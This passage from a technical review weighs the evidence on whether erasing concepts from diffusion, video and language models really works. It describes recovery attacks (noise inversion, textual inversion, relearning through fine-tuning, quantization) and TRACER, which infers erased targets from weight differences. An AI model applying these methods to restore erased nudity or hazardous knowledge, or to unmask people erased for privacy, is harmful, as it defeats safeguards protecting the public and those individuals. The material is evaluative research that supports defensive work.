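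An extreme case shows how an untrained network can manage this. Suppose the network always predicts that there is no noise at all. Each inversion step then only shrinks the latent, and after the last step

$$z_T=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}\;z_0 .$$

The supposed starting noise is just a faint copy of the picture, which sampling scales back up to the original without any contribution from the network. A random U-Net doesn't behave exactly like this, but Xiang and colleagues found that the squared length of its latents collapsed during inversion, when it should have grown.

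TINA+ penalises this collapse through its limit on squared length, which Xiang and colleagues call energy. For a latent with $D$ entries that gets noisier in the normal way, the energy has the mean $m_t=\bar\alpha_t\|z_0\|^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$, as in the discussion of inversion, and the variance

$$v_t=2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D+4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2.$$

The penalty depends on how many standard deviations the actual latent lies from that mean, and starts at ten below:

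$$r_t=\frac{\|z_t\|^2-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2 .$$

At full noise, the mean is about 16,384 and the standard deviation is about 181. The faint copy in the extreme case has almost no energy, so it lies about 90 standard deviations below the mean. But on the trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, the penalty rarely has any effect.

This constraint is an improvement, and other inversion tests should use it. But Xiang and colleagues designed it after seeing how the random network failed, then tested it on the same kind of network. The zeros in the last row show that they fixed that problem, but TINA+ may still produce false recoveries in other ways.

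### A trained network that never saw the target

Unlike a trained U-Net, a random one cannot remove noise. If the constraint forces the latent to contain a normal amount of noise, much of that noise will remain in the final image and spoil it. The third row of the table fits this explanation, since adding some noise at the start already cut the false recoveries.

A trained model is good at removing noise from any picture because it has learned about edges, skin, brick and sky from millions of images. The search could hide a faint imprint of a church in noise of normal length, which the energy constraint would allow, and a model that had never seen a church might still clean it up into something a classifier would accept as one.

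Photo editing relies on something similar. *ReNoise* (2024) inverts real pictures and notes that they are "not necessarily in the model distribution". *Teleportraits* (2025), which inserts a person into a scene, inverts the user's pictures of both and reports that two rounds of fixed-point correction per step reproduce them with high fidelity. A model can presumably do the same with pictures of people it has never encountered. However, neither method imposes the TINA+ constraint, so these results are a reason to doubt recovered images as proof, but they don't measure the false-recovery rate.

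A missing experiment that would be easy to run is to use TINA+ on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with photographs of private individuals who were not in its training data, and check the results with face matching. If TINA+ reproduced most of the faces, the 94% recovery of Taylor Swift after STEREO would be very weak evidence that STEREO had left the concept in the model. If it reproduced few, the recovery would be strong evidence.

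Xiang and colleagues also looked for evidence in the networks' activations. They took the starting noises that TINA+ had found for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, 50 for each, and passed each concept's noises through the ESD model from which that concept had been erased. In two-dimensional plots, the noises showed little grouping by concept, while the activations formed a clear cluster for each concept. They read this as consistent with leftover representations of the concepts. But the activations came from four differently edited models, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the models. Passing all 200 noises through one model would have avoided this.

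For textual inversion, there is at least some evidence from trained models. Pham and colleagues ran two controls:

- They trained two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One saw all ten digits and the other never saw a zero. They then used textual inversion to ask each for a zero.
- They used the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to learn words for four film characters. A search of LAION-5B had found many copies of Sonic and Miles Morales, few or no images of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the dataset.

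In both cases, textual inversion worked much worse for what the model had not seen. This is the right kind of comparison, and it counts against the view that a learned word supplies everything. But the paper shows only sample pictures, so we can't derive a value for $p_0$, and textual inversion may still have partly succeeded for what the model had not seen.

Some failed searches also suggest that example pictures alone are not enough to recover a concept. After Forget-Me-Not had erased churches, a search with 30 pictures of churches produced no churches. This evidence too is weaker than it looks, because Pham and colleagues found that models that resist the search can generate poor images in general.

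A model trained on filtered data could serve as a larger control if the filtering kept it from learning the concept. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data filtered for nudity, but it still drew exposed body parts in the ESD team's test, so it had learned at least some of the concept. A cleaner design would extend the MNIST experiment by training two models, one with the concept and one without, erasing the concept from the first, and running the same recovery test on both. The gap between their recovery rates would measure what the erasure left behind.

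### What counts as a recovered image

Before asking where a recovered concept came from, we should check that it is in the image. A high detection rate is not enough to show this. In SAE-Audit, the detector found a bicycle in every image after erasure with ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE and MACE, which looked like the most complete recovery in the study. But Shi and colleagues report that in these cases repeated bicycle frames displaced the person the prompt had asked for. They also describe cat fur without a cat, and painterly texture without the intended still life.

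To catch such cases, they compared each image's CLIP features with those of the edited model's ordinary output for the same prompt. Of the 40 concept-method pairs that counted as recovered, 31 also passed this check. But passing doesn't establish that the erased concept itself came back. All five recoveries of Seurat's style passed, but when the team checked two of them with a competing label for pointillism, the result was sensitive to that label, so the model may have produced dots in general rather than Seurat's style.

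Selecting the better results also inflates the numbers. SAE-Audit used two rules for choosing layers. One recovered 22 of the 67 pairs and the other 37, and the total of 40 comes from taking the better result for each pair. For cats after UCE, the better result was 76%. When the team fixed the vector in advance and generated fresh scenes, the detector found a cat in only 7 of 48 images, or 15%. That is better than the random vector, which produced none, but it falls short of the 20-point lead the team had originally required.

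Human ratings for the same concept and method were more encouraging. Three raters checked a sample of images for a recognisable cat and two features of the requested scene. Ten of the 20 images made with the chosen vector had all three, compared with one of 20 made with a random vector.

Inversion has its own selection problem. For the celebrity test, Xiang and colleagues used the same face detector to pick the 50 supplied pictures of each person and to judge the outputs. The detector will probably accept a close copy of a picture it has already accepted, even if the model contains no information about the person. This explains how a random network could score 88% for Taylor Swift.

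### Ranking the evidence

The table orders the main kinds of test by how much information about the target they give the model, from least to most. The order in the middle is a matter of judgment, because there is no common unit for measuring the information in a prompt, a vector and a half-finished picture.

| What the tester does | What this supplies about the target | What a recovery supports |
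|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on other things | Nothing directly, though training pictures made by the original model may pass on some of its behaviour | The weights still held most of what the model needs to draw the target |
| Adds random noise during sampling | Nothing, unless a detector or CLIP picks the best of many images | The same, if single images succeed often |
| Searches for a prompt | Some words, chosen with feedback about the target | The model can draw the target, or assemble something like it from a description |
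| Learns a new word | One vector of 768 numbers, fitted to a set of pictures | Some ability probably survived, but it is unclear how much |
| Adds a vector to the activations | A fixed direction per layer, taken from the original model | Later layers can turn this signal into the target or parts of it |
| Pushes each step with a classifier | A correction towards the target at every step | The model can draw the target under constant direction |
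| Hands over a half-finished image | The outline of one particular picture | The model can finish the target, and perhaps not begin it |
| Inverts a picture | Up to 16,384 numbers fitted to that picture | The model can reproduce the picture |
| Trains the model on the target | The target itself, written into the weights | Somebody can put the concept back |

The best evidence that erasure leaves a concept in place is therefore the return of erased objects after unrelated training, rather than the highest recovery rate. The clearest case is the EraseDiff model of Suriyakumar and colleagues, which generated cars again after training on pictures of things like trout and roses. Pictures of trout cannot teach a model what a car looks like. The main reservation is that the original model generated the training pictures, but its pictures of roses still contain no cars.

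Textual inversion is better evidence than the objection suggests, partly because its results depend so much on the model. In tests by Lu and colleagues, it usually recovered objects erased with UCE but rarely those erased with Task Vector, although both models received the same kind of help. TINA+'s recovery rates hardly vary with the erasure method, which fits the objection better.

Target training could become informative if researchers measured its speed. If erasure only suppressed a model's concept of churches, the model should relearn it from fewer pictures, or in fewer steps, than a comparable model never trained on churches. The DreamBooth and LURE experiments had no such comparison model, so their results can't distinguish fast relearning from ordinary learning.

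Passing a test that gives the model a lot of help is poor evidence that a concept survived, but failing one is quite good evidence that it did not. If a model can't finish a church from a clear outline, or can't learn to draw one from 30 pictures, it has probably lost the ability, provided that it still draws other buildings well. If it doesn't produce a church after training on roses, that is only weak evidence of a loss, because nothing in the training pushed it towards churches.

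### The edit can reveal what it erased

An erased model can also retain information about which concept the operator chose to remove. In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recover this information with TRACER, a method that compares the edited weights with the original ones and generates no images.

The made-up layer from the discussion of text inputs shows why this is possible. Blocking "a church", with embedding $e$, changed the weights by

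$$\Delta W=-\frac{(We)\,e^{T}}{\|e\|^2}.$$

The change $\Delta W$ contains $e$. If we multiply $\Delta W$ by the embedding $x$ of a candidate word, the squared length of the result is proportional to $(e^{T}x)^2$. Among embeddings of equal length, this is largest for the one pointing in the same direction as $e$, so we can try every word in a dictionary and see which gives the largest value.

Real edits are messier because they cover many layers and because text embeddings share a large component that would make some words look like targets after any edit. TRACER combines the changed layers and reduces the influence of the shared component. It picks the word that explains most of the change, then the word that explains most of what remains, and so on. It stops when the best remaining word no longer stands out from the rest, and treats the words already picked as the full list of targets.

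Deng and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER always identified the erased object when any of 12 unlearning methods had removed just one. These methods include AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which hold up well against searched prompts. For UCE, TRACER also identified sets of 20 erased objects exactly. In a comparison using a vocabulary of 1,000 names, the team told each identification method that ESD had erased five objects. Comparing images from before and after the edit found 16.2% of the targets, while TRACER found them all. The team reports TRACER's accuracy for exact sets of five after ESD as 94% in one place and 100% in another, but its advantage is large either way.

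The attack needs the original weights, which are public for Stable Diffusion, and a vocabulary that contains the target. It also doesn't show whether the edited model can still draw a church, because a model that had completely lost the concept would still differ from the original, and the attack could still find the word "church" from that difference.

Anyone who can run TRACER already has the original model and can use it to generate whatever was erased, so the new risk is to privacy. Deng and colleagues give the example of a provider that erases a few people to protect their privacy. If the provider releases the edited weights, someone with a list of candidate names may be able to work out which people it erased.

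## Do video, newer image and language generators show the same failures?

Most of the models discussed so far are versions of Stable Diffusion, which uses a U-Net to predict noise. Newer image generators usually replace the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and some don't use diffusion at all. Researchers have tried erasure and some of the recovery tests on these models, and have run related experiments on video and language models.

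### Image models without a U-Net

PixArt is a diffusion model whose noise predictor is a transformer. No erased version was publicly available, so Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase the concept of a parachute from the model. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+, which searches for starting noise that reproduces a given image, recovered them in 42 of 50 cases (84%).

TINA+ had the same success rate on parachutes after ESD edited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The match could mean that ESD leaves as much of the concept in a transformer as in a U-Net, but TINA+'s rates barely depend on the erasure method anyway. The team doesn't report testing TINA+ on a PixArt network with random weights, so we don't know whether the energy constraint prevents false recoveries there too.

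PixArt still receives the prompt through cross-attention layers. Flux, a newer family of image models from Black Forest Labs, has no separate cross-attention. It puts the text tokens and the image tokens in one sequence, and a single attention operation relates them all:

$$Q=[Q_{\text{text}};Q_{\text{image}}],\qquad K=[K_{\text{text}};K_{\text{image}}],\qquad W=\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}).$$

Methods like UCE rely on every cross-attention layer receiving the same embedding for "church", whatever the picture looks like. In Flux, the text tokens also take in information from the image and their vectors change from layer to layer, so these methods no longer have a fixed input to redirect.

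Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, measured how well several methods work on Flux when nobody tries to get around them. They used 109 I2P prompts for nudity and 235 for violence. The recovery rates with these plain prompts, in per cent, were:

| Method | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Flux | 44.0 | 65.5 |
| ConceptPrune, which removes neurons | 10.1 | 48.5 |
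| ESD, two versions | 14.7 and 21.1 | 58.7 and 54.9 |
| EraseAnything, designed for Flux | 29.4 | 53.2 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 53.6 |
| AC | 32.1 | 64.7 |
| AP | 44.0 | 61.3 |

AP had no effect on nudity, and no method had much effect on violence. Older methods also worked poorly on Flux in the study by Deng and colleagues. For many of these models, the main problem is that the initial erasure hardly worked.

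Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the erased models to restore the concepts, and nudity became much more common in all of them. The same training had this effect on the unedited model too, so the high rates partly reflect how strongly the training pushes any model towards nudity.

A low score on Ring-A-Bell, an older recovery test, can overstate how well a concept has been erased from Flux. The test compares pairs of prompts with and without the concept to find a direction in the text encoder's space that represents it. In Stable Diffusion's encoder, the words closest to the nudity direction are "nudes", "nude" and "naked", but in T5, the encoder that Flux uses, they are "matter", "taking" and "according". Even on the unedited Flux, the basic version of the test produced nudity in 40.4% of images, less than the original prompts did.

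### Generators that predict one token at a time

An autoregressive image generator builds a picture in the way a language model writes a sentence. A separate network turns each image into a sequence of visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer learns to predict them in order. For image tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$ and a prompt $c$,

$$p(x\mid c)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(x_k\mid x_{<k},c),$$

where $x_{<k}$ is the part of the picture that already exists. The model never denoises anything, so neither ESD nor image inversion applies as it stands.

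*OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD's reversed guidance to these models. The most direct adaptation compares the scores for the next token with and without the target prompt, but the two pictures soon diverge if the model generates them separately. By the 500th token, one may be halfway through a cola can and the other halfway through a beach, so the difference in scores is a poor measure of the prompt's effect. Training a model called Liquid this way ruined its pictures well before it removed the Coca-Cola logo.

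Obliviate uses the same unfinished picture $\hat x_{<k}$ for both predictions. It comes from the original model, responding to the target prompt. With $z$ for the original model's scores, the target for training is

$$z_{\text{tgt}}=z(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)-\eta\,\big[z(\hat x_{<k},c)-z(\hat x_{<k},\varnothing)\big].$$

This has the same form as ESD's target, with token scores in place of noise predictions. The method trains on every position in the picture at once. It also matches the whole probability distribution instead of a single best token, because many visual tokens look nearly alike and suppressing one would leave the others available.

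The table shows how often detectors found the target before and after erasure, in per cent:

| Target and prompts | Liquid | Emu3-Gen | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, T2I-RiskyPrompt | 45.8 → 3.7 | 45.9 → 5.0 | 62.1 → 18.1 |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 91.6 → 3.2 | 82.1 → 11.6 | 55.8 → 1.1 |
| Gore | 87.7 → 39.1 | 86.9 → 56.8 | 94.7 → 77.8 |
| Coca-Cola logo | 94.6 → 5.2 | 98.7 → 4.1 | 87.8 → 0.2 |

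As with diffusion models, a narrow target such as a logo is much easier to suppress than a broad one such as gore. The tests use a ready-made collection of Ring-A-Bell prompts that was not adapted to the erased models. Shakibania and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so these results show only that the models rarely produce nudity or the logo on the tested prompts.

The result of the edit also depends heavily on how the operator words the target. Emu3-Gen generated the Coca-Cola logo in 4.1% of test images after training with the phrase "Coca-Cola logo", but in 91.2% after training with a detailed description of white lettering on a red background. For nudity, the longer description worked better, with an average rate of 4.8% compared with 27.8% with the shorter wording. The detailed description of the logo evidently doesn't cover the brand's name, a problem that doesn't arise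 for nudity because it has no single name.

Erasure in Janus-Pro also became less effective as more objects were erased. The average detection rate for the erased objects was zero after erasing one or two, then 12.2% for three, 25.1% for four and 47.6% for five. The team made a separate adapter for each object and merged them, so the failure may come more from the merging than from the model's architecture. The longer lists also include different objects, which may explain some of the increase.

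### What time adds to video

A video model generates the frames of a clip together and uses attention to relate them, so a person keeps the same face and a parachute drifts smoothly. Erasure can also fail in more ways as a result. *CleanVideo* (2026) mentions flicker and inconsistent motion. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) reports "ghosting" when a negative prompt fails to remove an object cleanly, and loss of image quality after T2VUnlearning, which fine-tunes the weights.

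An erased concept can also return for a few frames. Suppose a parachute is clearly visible in 4 of a clip's 81 frames and absent from the rest. The average detection score is about 5%, which looks like a successful erasure, but anyone watching would see a parachute. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, therefore also measure the gap between the peak and the average:

$$\text{gap}=\max_f s_f-\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}s_f .$$

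Here $s_f$ is the detector's score for frame $f$ and $F$ is the number of frames. In the example the gap is about 95 points.

Their method, also called FADE, uses adapters whose strength varies from frame to frame. Removing this variation slightly improved the average score for erased objects, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but widened the gap from 2.7 to 8.5 points. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the version without the variation, in which erased objects more often reappear for a few frames.

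The same study shows how poorly image methods transfer to video. The team erased ten ImageNet objects, five painters' styles and nudity (16 concepts) at once from Wan2.1, an open video model. They scored only nine of the objects because the model can't generate the tenth, a tench. The average score was 77.8% for the unedited model, 71.6% after UCE, 63.5% after ESD-u and 54.0% after MACE.

Wan2.1 has cross-attention layers, so their absence can't explain UCE's failure here. FADE begins with a similar closed-form edit, which on its own also leaves the objects largely visible. The long list of targets may contribute to the failure, as it did for ESD on SDXL. But VideoEraser, which steers generation without changing the weights, lowered the score to 15.5% with the same list.

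### Probing an erased video model

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) applies textual inversion to video models from which concepts have been erased. It learns an embedding, five vectors long by default, from clips made by the unedited model, using 20 for each object, 30 for each celebrity and 100 for nudity.

Ordinary textual inversion optimizes an embedding to help the model predict the noise in these clips. Xie and colleagues point out that an embedding can do this without capturing the intended concept. If the clips show dogs, for example, an embedding that produces grass and leads but no dog will still reduce the error somewhat. They therefore add an alignment loss that compares the model's predicted clean clip with the original.

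The alignment loss is less different than it sounds. If $z_t=\alpha_tz_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$ is the noisy clip and $\hat\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, the predicted clean clip is $\hat z_0=(z_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$, so

$$\|\hat z_0-z_0\|^2=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t^2}\,\|\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\|^2 .$$

This loss is the ordinary error with more weight on the noisiest steps, where the model determines what the clip will contain. It may well help, since adding it raised the nudity rate from 22.2% to 28.9% on one model after T2VUnlearning. But an embedding that represents grass and dog leads could also reduce this loss, so the loss doesn't guarantee that the embedding represents the dog.

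Xie and colleagues tested negative prompts, SAFREE and T2VUnlearning. The rates below, in per cent, are from before and after learning the embedding:

| Target and model | Unedited | Negative prompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects, CogVideoX-2B | 56.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 14.5 → 19.5 | 7.4 → 10.3 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
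| Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

With negative prompts and SAFREE, nudity returned to about its original rate on both CogVideoX models, as expected for methods that leave the original weights in place. Much less returned with T2VUnlearning, which changes the weights. Its 1.3-point rise on CogVideoX-5B is too small to mean much because the team used a single random seed.

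T2VUnlearning did far worse in the FADE study, where the average object score after erasure was still 65.7%. That study erased 16 concepts together and used a different model, and either could explain the worse result.

The paper concludes that every method tested leaves some measurable ability behind, but the evidence for this is thin for objects and celebrities after T2VUnlearning. The classifier's score for objects rose slightly after the probe, but people's average rating of how recognisable the objects were fell from 0.70 to 0.52, compared with 1.34 for the unedited model. For celebrities, the ratings fell on both CogVideoX models. On the larger one, similarity to Donald Trump's face dropped from 0.12 to about zero. Either the model no longer held enough information to rebuild the face, or the search failed to find it.

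For nudity, the result after T2VUnlearning depends on where the search begins. Starting from the erased word's own embedding gave the 28.9% in the table, while a random starting point gave 19.4%, slightly below the rate without any probe. Both searches used the same example clips, which counts against the idea that the clips alone account for the recovered nudity. However, a test using only the random start would have found no sign of recovery.

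Xie and colleagues also describe "temporal re-emergence", in which a concept grows stronger as the clip goes on. They plot the detection score for each frame, averaged over many clips. For nudity on CogVideoX-2B with a negative prompt, the average was 0.26 and the variance across frames was 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01, so any upward trend is tiny. Averaging over clips can also hide brief returns of the concept if they happen at different moments. The FADE study avoids this by measuring each clip's peak.

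### Language models

Unlearning in a language model usually targets knowledge, such as the contents of some documents or facts that could help someone make a weapon. Researchers test it by asking questions, so they can divide the forgotten facts into two sets, retrain the model on one and ask about the other. If the sets are unrelated, the retraining data doesn't contain the answers, so any that return must come from what the model kept. Most recovery tests for image models don't separate the retraining data from the test material this cleanly.

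*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes this design and cites a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger, in which leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports less recovery. Most methods first lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 40%, close to the roughly 35% expected from guessing. Further training on similar but different data raised accuracy above 45% after one pass and to about 50% after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 40%.

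In one case the removal largely held. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used a method called JensUn to remove facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. Out of 60 questions on the other three topics, the model answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Retraining on ten questions about a single topic, Salem, brought back one correct answer on ten other Salem questions. A different test in the same paper retrained models on well-known facts from other fields, and accuracy on the removed facts rose to 58% for a rival method designed to resist relearning.

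Training on harmless data can restore unlearned knowledge in language models, as it can in image models. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained some unlearned biosecurity knowledge after training on general-purpose text, and that they regained more when the new data overlapped more with the unlearned data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to syntax as the underlying cause. Similarly, the prompts in the celebrity experiment by Suriyakumar and colleagues shared the wording "A portrait of", though the experiment did not separate the effect of the wording from that of the pictures.

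Language models can also regain knowledge without any training. To save memory, people often quantise a model, which means rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified the risk that this reverses unlearning, and *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. With $N$ bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

$$\Delta=\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^N}.$$

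If unlearning moved a weight by much less than the rounding step $\Delta$, the old and new weights will probably round to the same value, which erases the edit. Suppose the weights run from $-1$ to $1$ and unlearning moved one of them by 0.002. If its position between rounding boundaries is random, the chance that the change vanishes is $1-0.002/\Delta$, or about 74% with 8 bits and 98% with 4 bits.

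Larger edits survive rounding better. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* used a higher learning rate to make the edits larger, which helped but could also make the model worse in general. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), forgetting stayed largely intact at both 8 and 4 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced general ability. Rounding works the same way on an image model's weights, so a small erasure edit might also vanish when someone compresses the model to run on a home computer. None of the image and video experiments described so far tested this.

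### What is common and what depends on the architecture

The failure with the best evidence across more than one kind of system is that erased concepts return after further training. In Stable Diffusion and in language models, they returned even when the new data left out the target concept, though results varied widely between methods. The video and autoregressive studies here did not test such training, and Jiang and colleagues' further training of Flux targeted the erased concept itself.

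Erasing many concepts from one model also causes problems across architectures, including Stable Diffusion, SDXL and Janus-Pro. On Wan2.1, a single adapter trained on all 16 concepts lowered the average object score to 1.8%, but only by ruining the videos. FVD, the video counterpart of FID, rose from 147 to 729. FADE's separate adapters avoided most of this damage. This result and EBSG's separate corrections for images suggest that how a method combines its edits matters at least as much as the type of model.

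A model's architecture affects which erasure methods and recovery tests work at all. UCE needs a fixed text embedding to redirect, Ring-A-Bell needs an encoder in which related words lie close together, and image inversion needs a path from noise to picture. A recovery test may therefore fail on a new architecture because the test doesn't suit the model.

The half-finished image test could be adapted to an autoregressive generator by giving the erased model the first few hundred tokens of a picture of the target and letting it continue. Obliviate might do well on this test because its training uses unfinished pictures of the target. But that training always includes the target prompt, so the model might still finish the picture with an empty prompt.

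## Why does a concept survive, and why not erase harder?

One reason a concept can survive erasure is that the edit changed only how the model responds to a prompt. This is the guidance-based avoidance that Lu and colleagues contrast with destruction-based removal. The two correspond to different terms in the formula for drawing a picture $x$ from a prompt $c$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla_x\log p(x\mid c)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(c\mid x).$$

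The first term on the right pulls the sample towards pictures that are likely under the model whatever the prompt, and the second pulls it towards pictures that fit the prompt. Avoidance changes the second term, so the word "church" no longer leads to pictures of churches, but the model is still as likely as before to produce one without a prompt. Removal lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of churches, though the word may still pull samples towards them.

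### What avoidance and removal predict

After avoidance, the sampler should still produce a church if something other than the prompt "church" brings it close to one, such as a half-finished picture or a different word. The prompt itself should give varied pictures, because it no longer steers the sampler towards anything in particular. After removal, the other routes should fail too. The prompt should keep leading to the same nearby substitute, perhaps a barn, and pictures of similar buildings should get worse, because it is hard to make churches unlikely without affecting them.

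Lu and colleagues collected pictures at successive stages of erasure, and these fit the prediction about substitutes. They also measured how far the average CLIP features of 25 pictures per concept had moved from the original. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the erasure. With both forms of ESD it levelled off, as expected if the prompt had come to work like an empty one. Gradient ascent and Task Vector also did more damage to kept concepts, as expected if they remove the concept.

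This evidence infers the mechanism from the generated images, and for methods such as STEREO the tests disagree. How a method works is sometimes a better guide. AdvUnlearn usually edits only the text encoder, so it almost certainly works by avoidance. ESD's training objective doesn't include making churches less likely under an empty prompt, although ESD-u changes shared weights and may have that effect by accident.

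### Erasure that covers only its training prompts

We should expect avoidance if an erasure objective constrains the model only on the prompts it includes. This explanation has the most direct experimental support, because researchers have tested it by changing those prompts. AdvUnlearn and STEREO showed that training against adversarial inputs makes similar inputs much less effective. Pham and colleagues also report that erasing with varied prompts instead of a single keyword made models more resistant to a noise-based attack, a test designed for copyrighted characters, and Ring-A-Bell.

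In the paper's own results, adding its method to ESD made Mario more recognisable when the prompt described him without naming him. This makes it doubtful that the method erases concepts "more fundamentally", as the paper concludes.

Training on too few prompts is probably not the whole explanation either. TINA+, which uses an empty prompt, still recovered erased concepts from models trained against many adversarial inputs. Xiang and colleagues conclude that cutting the links between text and image leaves the visual knowledge in place, though recovering a concept by image inversion is weak evidence for that.

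Research on how models learn makes it plausible that the link between a prompt and a concept can break while the model keeps the ability to produce the concept. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) describes two phases in the training of small generative models. A model first acquires the ability to manipulate a concept, and plain prompts bring out that ability only later. Erasure might undo the second phase and leave the first, but this is an analogy, since the experiments concern learning rather than erasure.

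### Rebuilding the target from parts

Even a model that has truly lost a target may draw it by combining things it was supposed to keep. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, demonstrated this kind of combination in a very simple setting, with a diffusion model trained on 5,000 pictures of coloured shapes. Each picture had a label giving its shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small).

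The training set contained only some of the eight combinations, and no small blue triangles. The model first learned the combinations in this set. Around the 20th pass through the data, it began to produce combinations that differed from these in one attribute. Around the 40th, it could draw small blue triangles, which differed in two.

Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying three probabilities, one for each attribute. If each is 0.9, the score is $0.9^3\approx0.73$. If the model loses only the ability to make things blue, and that probability falls to 0.1, the score drops to about 0.08. An operator could stop the model from making small blue triangles by removing any one of the three attributes, but removing "blue" would also stop it from making blue circles.

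This means that even exact unlearning, the usual ideal, can fail to remove a concept. Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch on data without the target. If the target is small blue triangles, this model was in effect trained that way, and it still draws them.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, make the same argument about language models. In their example, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model must keep "big" and "striped" to describe zebras, so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it again. Removing "big" and "striped" too would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. They conclude that even exact unlearning can't replace filters on a model's inputs and outputs. They offer no experiments, and their argument assumes the model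 can learn from its prompt.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to Stable Diffusion. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models, and found cases in which models fail to combine concepts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had trouble generating a panda in an unusual colour and changed the background or lighting instead. The small model, when trained on a badly chosen set of combinations, drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training didn't fix this. Results for photographs of faces, labelled by gender, smile and hair colour, only partly matched those for shapes.

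Rebuilding a concept from its parts could explain why a detailed description brings Mario back. It does not explain well why cars returned after training on trout and roses, because that training did not teach the model how to assemble a car. For large image models, this explanation remains a conjecture.

### Shared features

The remaining explanation is that a model represents related concepts with overlapping features, so an edit must either leave some of the target's features in place or damage related concepts. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this overlap by recording the activations of one cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4 halfway through generation, for many prompts per concept. Their overlap coefficient, $\kappa$, is the fraction of the target's region of activations that other concepts share. They estimate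 it as the share of the target's samples that lie close to a sample from a neighbouring concept. The estimates were 0.27 for castles, 0.81 for horses and 0.89 for dogs.

They then applied 13 erasure methods to dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. A CLIP-based classifier judged the pictures. Here are eight of the methods, with the preservation figures relative to the unedited model, all in per cent:

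| Method | Target still recognised | Neighbours preserved | Unrelated concepts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19.4 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 19.3 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| SalUn | 6.3 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| TRUST | 5.8 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 0.6 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| CPE | 0.4 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| STEREO | 0.2 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

CPE and TRUST are newer methods designed to protect other concepts. None of the 13 methods removed more than 90% of the targets while preserving more than 80% of the neighbours. Most of the damage is to neighbours, as we would expect if they share features with the target. When TRUST erased horses, it moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for unrelated concepts.

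However, many of the "neighbours" are kinds of the target, such as puppy and labrador for dog, or foal and mare for horse. An operator who erases dogs presumably wants labradors gone too. The EMMA benchmark counts a picture of a cat from the prompt "kitten" as a failed erasure, while this evaluation counts a missing kitten as collateral damage. STEREO preserved only 1.8% of the neighbours for dog, but much of that loss may be intended.

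The overlap coefficient has the same weakness. Mares alone account for 0.78 of the horse's 0.81, so it mostly reflects female horses and is little evidence about donkeys. Still, sample pictures show that STEREO ruined donkeys, a distinct species, when it erased horses. Lu and colleagues similarly ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also remove Edvard Munch's style. Until someone decides such cases, it is unclear what an ideal erasure would preserve.

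For STEREO, preservation fell steadily as overlap increased, from 32.0% for castles to 1.8% for dogs. But four of the five targets are animals with similar coefficients, so Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, and tested four methods on them. As $\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83, the average preservation of neighbours fell from 65.0% to 58.8%. More overlap went with more damage, but the effect was small compared with the differences between methods.

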